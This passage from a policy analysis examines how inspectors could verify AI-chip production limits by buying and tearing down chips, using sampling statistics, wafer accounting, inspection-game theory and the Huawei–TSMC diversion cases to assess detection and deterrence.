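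The definition of an AI chip also needs work. The draft includes neural processing units, and the Kirin 9030 contains one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and leave the details to an annex.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests catching a foundry that under-reports its output by putting instruments on its chip-making machines, checking its purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring everything that leaves the site. His inspectors would also pick chips at random, but from the serial numbers registered at a declared data centre or store, and the operator would have to show them those chips. Baker offers this as evidence that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, not as a policy recommendation.

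*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also relies on factory visits. Inspectors could use a factory's floor area or number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on its output. They could also take chips partway through production and check them for any control features a treaty requires. A foundry might evade these visits by hiding some of its manufacturing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. It proposes a registry of production sites, custody records for components, and inspections backed by cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits.

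None of these main measures depends on buying chips. This is reasonable because an inspector inside a factory can catch a false declaration months before the chips go on sale, and can see output that will never go on sale. But a government has to let the inspector in, and foundries have trade secrets to protect. Market sampling doesn't need the foundry's cooperation, and it could also expose an undeclared foundry if the process fingerprint of a purchased die matched no known fingerprint.

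The record of nuclear inspections suggests that an independent source like this would be valuable. According to Baker, an early inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In three of the four countries where inspectors investigated undeclared facilities, the leads came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

### How many chips to buy

Suppose that a fraction f of the units on sale is misdeclared and the inspector buys n of them at random. Each purchase has a probability of 1 − f of being a correctly declared unit, so all n are correct with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one misdeclared unit is therefore

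1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To reach 95%, n has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f).

| Share misdeclared | Chance with 2 units | With 5 units | With 10 units | Units needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2,995 |

By these figures, if SMIC had supplied a fifth of the Ascend 910C's dies, five randomly chosen cards would have included none of them about one time in three.

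For a small fraction f, the sample needed is roughly 3 ÷ f, and total production hardly affects it. A sample of 299 chips is as good for detecting 1% of ten million chips as 1% of 100,000. This is a problem for enforcing a cap, because 1% of ten million is 100,000 chips, which matters a great deal if they are accelerators.

If all 59 units in a sample are correctly declared, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the total is misdeclared. But if the true share were 2%, a sample of that size would still contain no misdeclared units about 30% of the time.

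Baker uses the same formula, with f as the number of chips needed for a serious violation divided by the number in existence. He assumes 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far above current production, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually. That is conceivable only because they would examine the chips where they are. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,250 each. At that price, buying 58,000 would cost about $1.8 billion, excluding the cost of dissection.

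### When the formula misleads

The calculation assumes that each purchase is an independent random draw, which is hard to arrange. Suppose the inspector buys 59 phones that come from only five production batches, and every batch is either entirely correct or entirely misdeclared. The 59 phones then provide no more information than five independent samples, and the chance of catching a 5% violation falls from 95% to 23%.

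It also assumes that the laboratory makes no mistakes. The inspector can allow for missed violations fairly easily by testing more units. If the laboratory recognises only 90% of misdeclared dies, the inspector needs 332 units instead of 299 to detect a share of 1%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the laboratory wrongly flags one correct die in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 299 correct dies, and the inspectorate could accuse an honest foundry.

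The formula overstates the sample needed for rare products. If only 100 cards exist and five are misdeclared, the inspector needs 45 of them, not 59, for a 95% chance of finding at least one, because each correctly declared card examined raises the share of misdeclared cards among the rest.

Statistics matter much less when a foundry falsely declares every unit of a part number. If it declares a processor as an older product but makes every unit on N+3, f is 1 and one specimen is enough. The same is true if every unit it declares as a network chip is an accelerator. TechInsights could learn so much from one Mate 60 Pro because, as far as anyone knows, SMIC made the processor in all of them.

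A foundry could try to exploit this by making most units of a part number as declared and a few differently. But the two versions would need separate masks and tests, and would have to work on the same circuit board. That is practical when two foundries supply interchangeable dies, as TSMC and SMIC reportedly did for the 910C, but it would be a poor way to hide accelerators among phone processors. The inspector would therefore usually learn more from testing a few units of every part number than from testing hundreds of one.

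### Chips that never go on sale

If every misdeclared die goes straight into a private data centre, f among the chips on sale is zero and no sample is large enough. A small leak onto the market helps surprisingly little. Suppose that 10% of a foundry's chips are misdeclared, that 90% of its correctly declared chips reach the market, and that 1% of the misdeclared ones do. The misdeclared share of the chips on sale is then

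(0.10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.12%

The inspector would need about 2,430 random purchases for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 29 if both kinds were equally easy to buy. A tip about a second-hand server card would be more useful than most of those purchases. TechInsights found the TSMC die by examining an Atlas card, an obvious product to check, and would have had little chance of finding it in a random sample of everything TSMC made.

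The inspector can also look for declared products that nobody seems to be selling. Suppose a foundry declares four million phone processors for a market where people buy 50 million phones a year. The processor should be in 8% of new phones, so the chance of buying 36 phones at random and not finding it is just under 5%. In practice the inspector wouldn't need to buy 36 phones, because product listings, repair shops and published teardowns would normally show whether the processor was in use.

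If millions of people supposedly own a processor and nobody can find one, the declaration is probably false, though the manufacturer may be building up stock for a launch, may have cancelled the product, or may have sold it in industrial equipment that few outsiders see. Production alone can take six months, so an inspector might wait a year before treating the absence as suspicious. The agreement could then oblige the foundry to name its customer, and the customer to hand over units from stock.

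A foundry that expected this check could make a real phone processor in small numbers and put a few thousand phones on sale. An inspector who bought one and opened it would find the declared chip. To expose the deception, the inspector would have to work out how many such phones there were.

### Checking the chips against the wafers

Suppose the foundry declares 10,000 wafers of a phone processor with a die area of 140 mm², about the size of the Kirin 9030. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation for the number of whole dies per wafer is

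π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge. With a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 448 dies per wafer, or about 4.5 million in total. These are gross dies, including those that don't work.

Now suppose the foundry secretly uses 1,000 of the wafers for a 650 mm² accelerator. Each of these wafers holds 82 dies, so the foundry makes about 82,000 accelerators before any losses. The number of wafers is still 10,000, but the foundry has made about 450,000 fewer phone processors than it declared, a shortfall of a tenth.

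To detect the shortfall, the inspector needs to know how many phones the manufacturer sold and what share of the dies worked (the yield). If the true yield is 80%, 10,000 wafers should have produced 3.6 million working phone processors, but the 9,000 wafers the foundry really used for phones produced only 3.2 million. The foundry can hide the difference by reporting a yield of 72%. The inspector cannot disprove this by buying phones, because the failed dies never went into them.

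The table shows how much the foundry could divert before the number of phones became too low to explain. This amount is smaller when the inspector knows the yield more precisely.

| What the inspector knows about the yield | Working chips expected from 10,000 wafers | Wafers the foundry could divert unnoticed | Gross accelerator dies from those wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–90% | 3.1–4.0 million | 1,250 | 102,500 |
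| 75–85% | 3.4–3.8 million | 625 | 51,250 |
| 78–82% | 3.5–3.7 million | 250 | 20,500 |

A smaller share of the accelerators would work, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall on the wafer at random with density D, the yield for a die of area A is e^(−AD). An 80% yield on the phone processor implies about 0.16 defects per cm², which would give the 650 mm² accelerator a yield of about 35%. The 1,000 diverted wafers would produce about 29,000 defect-free accelerators, and some of the others would be usable with their faulty cores switched off.

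That is still a serious violation. If each flawless chip had a third of an H100's performance, together they would equal almost 10,000 H100s. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows unmonitored clusters of no more than 16. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so these accelerators could be near the smallest size that other methods could detect, and below it if the owner spread them over several sites.

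The inspector can also use defect density to challenge the reported yield. A yield of 72% on the phone processor implies 0.23 defects per cm². If the foundry's other products on the same node imply 0.16, the foundry would have to explain why this one is so much worse. The agreement could also require the foundry to keep the test results for every wafer and the rejected dies. The foundry could forge the results, but showing inspectors 450,000 rejected phone processors would be much harder if it had never made them. If an independent OSAT packaged the chips, the inspector could also check the reported yield against the OSAT's count of the dies it received.

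Serial numbers can substitute for sales figures if the manufacturer numbers its products consecutively from 1. If an inspector has k randomly chosen units and the highest number among them is m, a standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. With 20 units, the typical error is about 5%. Even one unit may be enough to justify an inquiry. If a foundry has declared 50,000 accelerators and an inspector finds a card numbered 87,000, the discrepancy needs an explanation. A manufacturer can easily defeat this method by assigning serial numbers at random.

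### A precedent for undercover purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has bought chips and other electronic parts undercover. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes its search for counterfeit military components on online trading platforms. Investigators set up a fictitious company with an invented owner and employees, a website, postal and email addresses, and an entry in the government's register of contractors. Two of the three platforms they approached admitted the company, one without all the documents it had asked for, and the third refused. None of the platforms contacted the company's references, which were also fictitious.

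When GAO investigators asked for quotes, 396 vendors replied, 334 of them in China. The vendors who supplied the parts had usually answered within a day. GAO bought 16 parts, and none was legitimate. An independent laboratory, SMT Corp., classed all 12 parts with genuine part numbers as "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. Vendors sold the other four under part numbers that didn't exist.

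The investigation shows that an inspectorate could buy chips under cover without an elaborate operation, although one refusal in three is a reason to set up several buyers. It also shows that relying on unknown vendors is risky. Counterfeiters had sanded off the original markings and printed new ones. In one lot, the laboratory found dies from a competitor of the supposed manufacturer. An inspector who bought a supposed SMIC chip from such a vendor might accuse SMIC over a die it never made.

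For ordinary consumer products, the inspector can reduce this risk by buying from authorised shops. For rarer products, the inspector should buy the same part from several unrelated sellers, but may find it hard to establish that they are unrelated. Two of GAO's vendors, for example, used different company names but gave identical payment details.

GAO warned that its results could not show how common counterfeiting was. It had bought mostly hard-to-find parts and chosen among the cheapest offers, and all 16 parts came from China. In a random sample, 16 failures out of 16 would have implied with 95% confidence that at least 83% of the parts on sale were false. An inspectorate that followed up tips and suspicious offers might find many violations, but it would likewise be unable to estimate how much of a foundry's output they represented. It should therefore choose some of its purchases at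 random from the list of declared products and keep those results separate.

### Cheap tests before destructive ones

SMT Corp. usually looked at and X-rayed every piece in a lot, then put two pieces under an electron microscope and opened several. It used the cheap tests to choose which pieces to open. In one lot, it opened five pieces whose side markings didn't match.

All 12 parts failed the visual inspection. Nine failed when the laboratory opened them, but only three failed the X-ray test. An inspectorate could not expect visual inspection to work as well. Counterfeiters leave scratches and uneven lettering when they rework old parts, whereas a manufacturer that misdeclared its own product would sell it in a genuine package with perfect markings. X-rays would not distinguish two similar dies from different foundries either. The inspectorate would also need electrical tests, and would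 have to open at least one unit of each product.

It could handle each part number as follows.

1. Buy three units at different times, through buyers with no visible connection to the inspectorate.
2. Photograph and seal each unit on arrival, and record everyone who handles it afterwards.
3. X-ray all three and test them electrically, to see whether they are alike.
4. Open one, measure the die and photograph its floorplan. Make cross-sections if the node is in question or anything looks wrong, and on a random tenth of the other dies.
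5. If the die contradicts the declaration, remove the die from another unit and send it to a second laboratory without its markings, mixed with dies of known origin.
6. Keep the third unit sealed, so that the foundry can have its own expert examine it.

The second laboratory greatly reduces the risk of a false accusation. If each laboratory wrongly flags one correct die in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will flag the same correct die only once in a million. Their mistakes might not be independent, however, because two laboratories that compared the die with the same mislabelled reference die could easily make the same error. Testing the dies of known origin would also gradually show how often each laboratory is wrong.

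The inspector would need a sample of dozens or hundreds of chips only if the three units differ, because the part number may then have more than one source. At the speed Helinski and colleagues achieved, testing 299 chips electrically would take 65 hours of machine time. The laboratory would then open only a few chips from each group that the tests revealed.

Because accelerators are hard to buy, a production agreement could let inspectors choose cards at random from those registered at a declared data centre, as in Baker's scheme, and take a few away. This would require the consent that market sampling was meant to avoid. But a data-centre operator has less to hide than a foundry, since a card reveals little about the foundry's manufacturing secrets that a commercial buyer couldn't already learn.

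### What a year would cost

A modest programme might check 100 part numbers a year, 90 of them in phones and similar devices and ten in accelerator cards. The inspectorate would buy three units of each, for a total of 270 devices and 30 cards.

| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 270 at $1,235, the price of a Mate 60 Pro+ | $0.3 million |
| Accelerator cards | 30 at $31,250, the price of an H100 | $0.9 million |
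| Laboratory equipment | $30 million, spread over ten years | $3 million |
| Maintenance | 10% of the equipment's price | $3 million |
| Buyers and laboratory staff | 20 people at $200,000 | $4 million |
| Second laboratory | 20 dies at $50,000 | $1 million |
| Total | | About $12 million |

Only the device and card prices come from published figures, and the rest are assumptions. If everything except the purchases cost twice as much, the total would be about $23 million.

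SemiAnalysis valued the TSMC wafers used in Huawei's accelerators at $500 million, and even the higher total is less than 5% of that. Purchases are only about a tenth of the $12 million, so the inspectorate could afford to buy a fourth or fifth unit of most products.

Buying large random samples of accelerators would greatly increase the budget. At the price of an H100, 299 cards would cost $9.3 million and 2,995 would cost $94 million. For samples of that size, the inspectorate would have to borrow cards from declared data centres, test them without damaging them and return them. Infrared photographs could help it choose the few dies worth opening.

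## Whether discovery after the fact deters: the cases compared

A programme of that size would probably expose some false declarations. Its sponsors would also hope to deter foundries from making them, but a foundry could instead take more care over where its misdeclared chips ended up. The Huawei and MinerVA cases are the best public evidence of how companies and governments behave once a laboratory has identified a chip.

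| Chip | Claimed or assumed | What the specimen showed | Detection lag | Made before discovery | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVA miner | A 7 nm chip from an unnamed foundry | SMIC's N+1 process | About 12 to 18 months | Unknown, probably few | No known penalty |
| Kirin 9000s (Mate 60 Pro) | Foundry not named; possibly old TSMC stock | SMIC's N+2 process | Probably about half a year | Unknown | Worldwide publicity |
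| Kirin 9030 (Mate 80) | 5 nm, 6 nm or improved N+2 | SMIC's N+3 process | Probably about half a year | Unknown | No known penalty |
| Ascend 910B | Made by SMIC, by outside accounts; ordered by Sophgo, by TSMC's records | A TSMC die | 9 to 39 months | Two to three million dies | TSMC cut off Sophgo; the US restricted Sophgo and issued the foundry rule |
| Ascend 910C | A Chinese-made accelerator | The same TSMC die, with Korean memory | At most nine months from mass shipments to publication | Drawn from the same two to three million dies | China banned dealings with TechInsights |

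Only the 910B case seems to have involved a false statement to a foundry. None of the cases shows how a foundry behaves when it has to file declarations and knows that inspectors may buy its products.

TechInsights publicly identified three successive SMIC processes between 2022 and 2025, but SMIC still moved to a denser one each time. It had little reason to stop, because the US had already put it on a restricted trade list in December 2020 and had no control over its factories. Huawei sold its phones in ordinary shops, so it can't have expected to keep their processors secret for long. TSMC, by contrast, ended the supply of Ascend dies because it was able to and had a lot to lose if it didn't.

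### When a false declaration pays

For the prospect of a teardown to deter a foundry, the foundry has to expect that someone will find the misdeclared chips, that this will happen soon enough to matter, and that the penalty will exceed the gain. Leaving time aside, the condition is

p × F > G

where p is the probability of discovery, F the penalty and G the gain from the violation.

The Sophgo order shows roughly how much money is at stake, although TSMC says it was deceived and there is no public evidence that it knew. The wafers were worth about $500 million. At TSMC's 2024 gross margin of about 56%, a foundry would have made about $280 million on them. If the fine were $1 billion, twice the value of the wafers, any probability of discovery above 28% would deter a foundry that cared only about money. The true gain could be much smaller, because the foundry might have sold the same capacity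 to a lawful customer.

Deterrence can therefore require far fewer specimens than reliable detection. If 5% of the units on sale are misdeclared, seven random purchases give a 30% chance of finding at least one, while a 95% chance requires 59 purchases. But if the misdeclared chips never go on sale, the chance of finding one is close to zero, and no realistic fine is large enough to deter.

The speed of discovery determines how many chips the violator gains:

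chips gained = production rate × detection lag

The true total and period are uncertain, but suppose TSMC made three million dies for Huawei at a steady rate over two years. Each month before discovery then gave Huawei 125,000 dies. Discovery after 12 months would have halved the total to 1.5 million, and after six months would have cut it to 750,000. A cooperating foundry can also hold back the wafers still in production when the inspector alerts it, though one working with the violator will presumably finish them.

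Earlier discovery doesn't necessarily deter a foundry better if the fine is proportional to sales. Suppose the inspector finds the $500 million order halfway through. The foundry has made $140 million and pays a fine of $500 million, for a net loss of $360 million. It would have made $280 million if nobody had noticed. It is deterred only if the probability of discovery exceeds 44%, compared with 28% when discovery comes at the end. Early discovery keeps 1.5 million dies out of the violator's hands, but it also halves the fine. A large minimum penalty, or the loss of access to a market, would avoid this problem.

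Huawei, the buyer, would not pay the fine TSMC might face, and it could gain much more than the amount of that fine. SemiAnalysis estimated that the TSMC dies were enough for 1.85 million accelerators. If Huawei gained just $1,000 from each after all its costs, its total gain would be $1.85 billion.

### Inspection as a game

In the simple condition, p is fixed, but a violator can choose when to cheat and an inspector can choose when to look. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In his model, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side may cheat once, and it can see when an inspection has been used.

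Suppose an inspector can make only one inspection across two half-years. A violator gains one point by cheating undetected and loses one if caught. If the inspector always waits for the second half-year, the violator cheats in the first, but if the inspector inspects in the first, the violator can cheat safely in the second. The inspector does best to inspect in the first half-year with a probability of one third, and otherwise to wait. The violator can still gain a third of a point on average.

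If the violator can't see the inspection, as with an undercover purchase like the GAO's, the inspector picks either half of the year with equal probability. The violator is then caught half the time it cheats, and its average gain falls to zero. Secret buying therefore helps even if the number of purchases stays the same.

Unlike the events in Dresher's model, chips also remain available after the violation. A purchase in December can reveal a die from March. An inspector who cared only about eventual discovery could wait until the end of the year and catch violations from both halves, but the violator would by then have received many more chips. When to buy therefore depends partly on how the inspector weighs a higher chance of discovery against a shorter lag.

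*Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), explains why an inspector can benefit from committing to a plan. Without a commitment, an inspector who expects everyone to comply is tempted to save money by inspecting less, which makes cheating attractive. The result is some cheating and some inspection. If the inspector has to keep to an announced inspection rate just high enough to make cheating unprofitable, the other side does best to comply.

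This suggests that a sampling programme should publish its budget and the number of products the inspectorate will buy each year, but keep secret which products it will buy and when. Commercial laboratories make no such commitment, so a foundry with an obscure product can't tell whether the probability of a teardown is 30% or close to zero, and may reasonably assume it is close to zero.

### A significant quantity of accelerators

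Nuclear inspectors have targets for both how much material they need to detect and how quickly they need to detect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, published as INFCIRC/153, aims at "timely detection" and at deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

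The time limits depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The agency usually aims to detect a diversion within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for processing, three months if the same materials are in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

There is no comparable agreed quantity for accelerators. One possible starting point is the threshold in the US rule of November 2026 on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that threshold as 12 million on the US performance score, summed over all the chips involved. This is about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Another is 10,000 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues regard as roughly the smallest data centre intelligence services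 could probably locate.

Converting these amounts into Huawei's chips requires assuming that each TSMC die in a 910C performs about 390 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half the 780 trillion usually quoted for the package. Each die would then score about 6,200. The table assumes a rate of 125,000 dies a month.

| Possible significant quantity | Equivalent in TSMC-made Ascend dies | Time to make them |
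|---|---|---|
| 12 million on the US score | About 1,900 | Half a day |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 25,000 | Six days |

On either definition, the Sophgo order passed a significant quantity almost as soon as finished dies began to leave the factory. Even the shortest estimate of the detection lag, nine months, was far too long to prevent this. With that lag, an inspector could catch a violator before it had 25,000 dies only if it made fewer than about 2,800 a month. With a lag of 39 months, the limit would be about 640 a month.

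Market sampling also cannot use the nuclear agency's time limits, which give inspectors a chance to act while a state is still processing the material. An accelerator on sale is already packaged and mounted on a card, and the buyer may need only days or weeks to put it to use.

Discovering accelerators late can still be useful, even if discovering a finished bomb late might not be. An accelerator is used for several years, so governments that found the chips after one year and had them switched off could deny the owner most of the benefit. That would require access to the data centre, and nobody outside China could have Huawei's Ascend chips switched off.

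### What violators have paid

Most of the evidence on penalties comes from US export law, which sets a maximum fine of twice the value of the transactions. According to Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, the Commerce Department usually begins by sending a company a proposed charging letter and giving it 30 days to respond.

No charge, settlement or fine against TSMC appears to have become public by late 2026. In August, 22 months after TSMC found out about the diversion, Moolenaar still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential". These investigations often take years, so the delay doesn't show that TSMC will escape punishment. But Washington may also be reluctant to punish a company it needs. Reuters noted that the US and Taiwan were renegotiating their trading relationship when news of the possible fine emerged in April 2025. By October 2026, TSMC was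 investing $265 billion in US chip manufacturing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*.

Other export cases show how much companies have paid, but they involve equipment and other goods rather than misdeclared chips, so they indicate only the scale of penalties. *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) gives the figures for Applied Materials, which supplied SMIC. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes the fine on Exyte, a German company whose Chinese subsidiary also dealt with SMIC. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) covers Bosch's sales to Huawei, and Reuters covers those by the disk-drive maker Seagate.

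| Company | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Exyte | About $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Seagate | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | At most 27% |
| TSMC | About $500 million | None public; $1 billion or more reported as possible | 200% at $1 billion |

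Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, but most settlements are below it, often far below, according to the legal website Mondaq. At the rates Exyte, Bosch and Seagate paid, a foundry with a gross margin of 56% would still profit from the violation even if discovery were certain, unless it also lost customers or market access.

Slow enforcement weakens the threat further. For a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $1 billion fine due in four years is equivalent to a fine of about $680 million today. That would raise the probability of discovery needed for deterrence from 28% to 41%.

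Even the maximum fine may look small beside the business at stake. Applied Materials worried that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion of business a year at risk, according to the sanctions-research company Kharon. So it sent partly built machines to South Korea to be finished and shipped them to SMIC from there. A lawyer told Kharon that the size of the company's fine seemed to reflect a perception that big companies take little notice of small fines. A $1 billion fine would equal about four days of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

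The Applied Materials case also shows that a penalty can deter a company only if the company recognises that it is breaking the rules. Kharon quotes BIS as finding that the company had "incorrectly concluded" that finishing the machines abroad made them foreign products. But Arnold & Porter report that BIS also cited evidence of active evasion. Under a production limit, a foundry could use an unclear definition of an accelerator in a similar way.

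Companies and their managers can face consequences beyond fines. Evertiq reports that the Applied Materials employees responsible for the shipments, including senior executives, have left the company. The settlement also includes a three-year ban on exporting under US rules, which takes effect only if the company breaks the terms. Such a ban could be worse than any fine for a company that depends on US technology. Managers might fear prison more than either, but the US Justice Department closed its investigation without action. Taiwan does not yet treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, but it plans to, Asianet Newsable reported in October 2026, citing Bloomberg.

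### Foundries, shell customers and states

A foundry like TSMC has foreign customers, needs US equipment and operates where courts can reach it, so it has much more to lose than the profit on one order. This kind of foundry is the most likely to be deterred from misdeclaring its own production, and the threat of penalties should also make it check its customers more carefully.

TSMC can't check everything, however. In the annual report it published in April 2025, it warned that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who finally uses its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). The warning is partly a legal defence, since TSMC was under investigation at the time, but it is also true. Beyond some point, higher penalties would lead TSMC to refuse honest customers without making it better at identifying dishonest ones.

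Penalties also affect whether a foundry helps an investigation. TSMC connected the Ascend die to Sophgo by searching its own files, then alerted the US authorities. Exyte also reported its violations voluntarily, but still paid more than half the value of the goods. A foundry that gains little by coming forward may not search its files very hard. One case is weak evidence of how BIS usually treats companies that report themselves, but a production agreement should make the reward for doing so clear.

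SMIC is in a different position. It is already under US restrictions, so it has suffered much of what the US could threaten, and it has customers at home. The Chinese government also has more influence over it than any foreign regulator. An American finding that SMIC had misdeclared its output would probably deter it only if Beijing wanted it to comply.

A shell company created to place one order may have almost nothing to lose if it is caught, because it can disappear once it has the chips. Sophgo, by contrast, was a working chip designer with other products, so losing TSMC as a supplier and ending up on a US trade list presumably hurt it. The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms evade foundries' checks through shell companies. A foundry can make this harder by asking for a deposit that it returns only after an inspector has traced some of the finished products, which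 gives even a customer with no other business something to lose.

A state's gain depends on how many accelerators it could otherwise obtain. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 without foreign foundries. The 2.9 million TSMC dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or about seven years of production at that rate. Hardly any fine on a foundry would outweigh that gain for a government that wanted the chips.

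Other estimates make the diverted dies look less valuable. In December the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited reports that capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. At two million a year, the TSMC dies would equal less than nine months of production. A state with that much capacity would have less reason to deceive a foreign foundry, but it could more easily exceed a production limit at home.

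A state that broke a treaty would be punished mainly by the other parties, which might resume their own production or impose sanctions. A teardown could make that response more likely because any government can buy the same chip and have its own laboratory repeat the measurements, whereas intelligence agencies often can't publish their evidence. Acting on the results would still be a political decision, and the Huawei cases don't show what the other governments would decide.

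### What changed after the Ascend finding

Foundries check their customers more closely than they did before October 2024. Moolenaar writes that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over concerns similar to those about Sophgo. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, describes further checks on customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks also apply to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the US, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

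Since the November 2026 rule took effect, TSMC has generally offered affected Chinese designers without a US licence only its 28 and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

These changes are good evidence that a teardown can lead to better controls, but weaker evidence of deterrence, because governments ordered many of them. In November 2024 the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop sending China chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. The foundry rule followed in January. Yet a source quoted by The Straits Times said some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until the new rule took effect in November 2026. After the Sophgo affair, TSMC evidently kept the part of this business that it believed the rules allowed.

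The period when the foundry rule was in doubt, from May 2025 to November 2026, provides a rough test. If only a binding rule had kept foundries careful, some of them should have become less careful. If Moolenaar was right that they kept following the rule, they may have feared a penalty or another scandal, though they may also have expected BIS to restore the rule. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was less confident that they had complied. She cited a press report that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of advanced chips to reach Beijing. Neither Moolenaar nor Warren had published evidence of what the foundries shipped.

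The strongest evidence against deterrence is that Huawei kept the chips. It assembled TSMC dies into accelerators and sold them for at least a year after the discovery. Anyone planning a similar order would learn that the supplier may stop delivering and be fined, but the buyer keeps whatever has arrived. That gives the buyer a reason to order as much as possible before anyone notices.

Beijing's ban on TechInsights may make future discoveries harder, and so could violators who sell only to trusted data-centre operators. Chinese companies may also become less willing to say where goods go, as Kharon's lawyer expected after Beijing told businesses to ignore certain US sanctions. Each of these responses would make discovery less likely without reducing the number of misdeclared chips.

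### Telling deterrence from concealment

An inspector who finds fewer violations than last year can't conclude that foundries committed fewer, because the inspector may have caught a smaller share of them. Suppose foundries misdeclare 20 products and the inspector has a 30% chance of catching each one, and so finds six on average. If that average later falls to two, foundries may be misdeclaring only six or seven products, or they may still be misdeclaring 20 and the chance of catching each one may have fallen to 10%.

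If the inspectorate finds fewer violations, manufacturers may be committing fewer or it may be missing more. To tell which, it needs to measure how often it detects them. It could arrange for a cooperating manufacturer to sell a few deliberately misdeclared products without telling the inspectorate's buyers or laboratory. If they keep finding 30% of these test products while finding fewer real violations, deterrence is the better explanation. The test products would have to be as hard to buy as real violations, including some sold only to data centres, or the measured detection rate would be too high.

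The inspectorate could also test deterrence by varying its sampling. It might announce that it will check one randomly chosen group of products three times as often as another, and later audit both through factory records. If the audit found fewer false declarations in the heavily checked group and no increase in the other, the threat of teardowns would have deterred violations. An increase in the other group would mean that foundries had moved their violations there.

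Wafer accounts provide a separate check on whether a foundry has stopped making undeclared accelerators. If it has, it should either use the freed capacity for products that people can find or consume less material. If it still consumes as much silicon and chemicals as before, but its declared products don't account for them, it has more likely hidden the production than ended it.

The Sophgo case lacks evidence of when TSMC made the dies in newer Huawei accelerators. Nobody has publicly reported finding one made after October 2024, which could mean that TSMC's screening works or that nobody has opened the right card. Warren has asked BIS for the foundries' quarterly reports and the forms they use to vet designers. Those records could show whether suspicious orders have become rarer or have moved to customers that look more respectable, which an outside laboratory can't learn from the chips.
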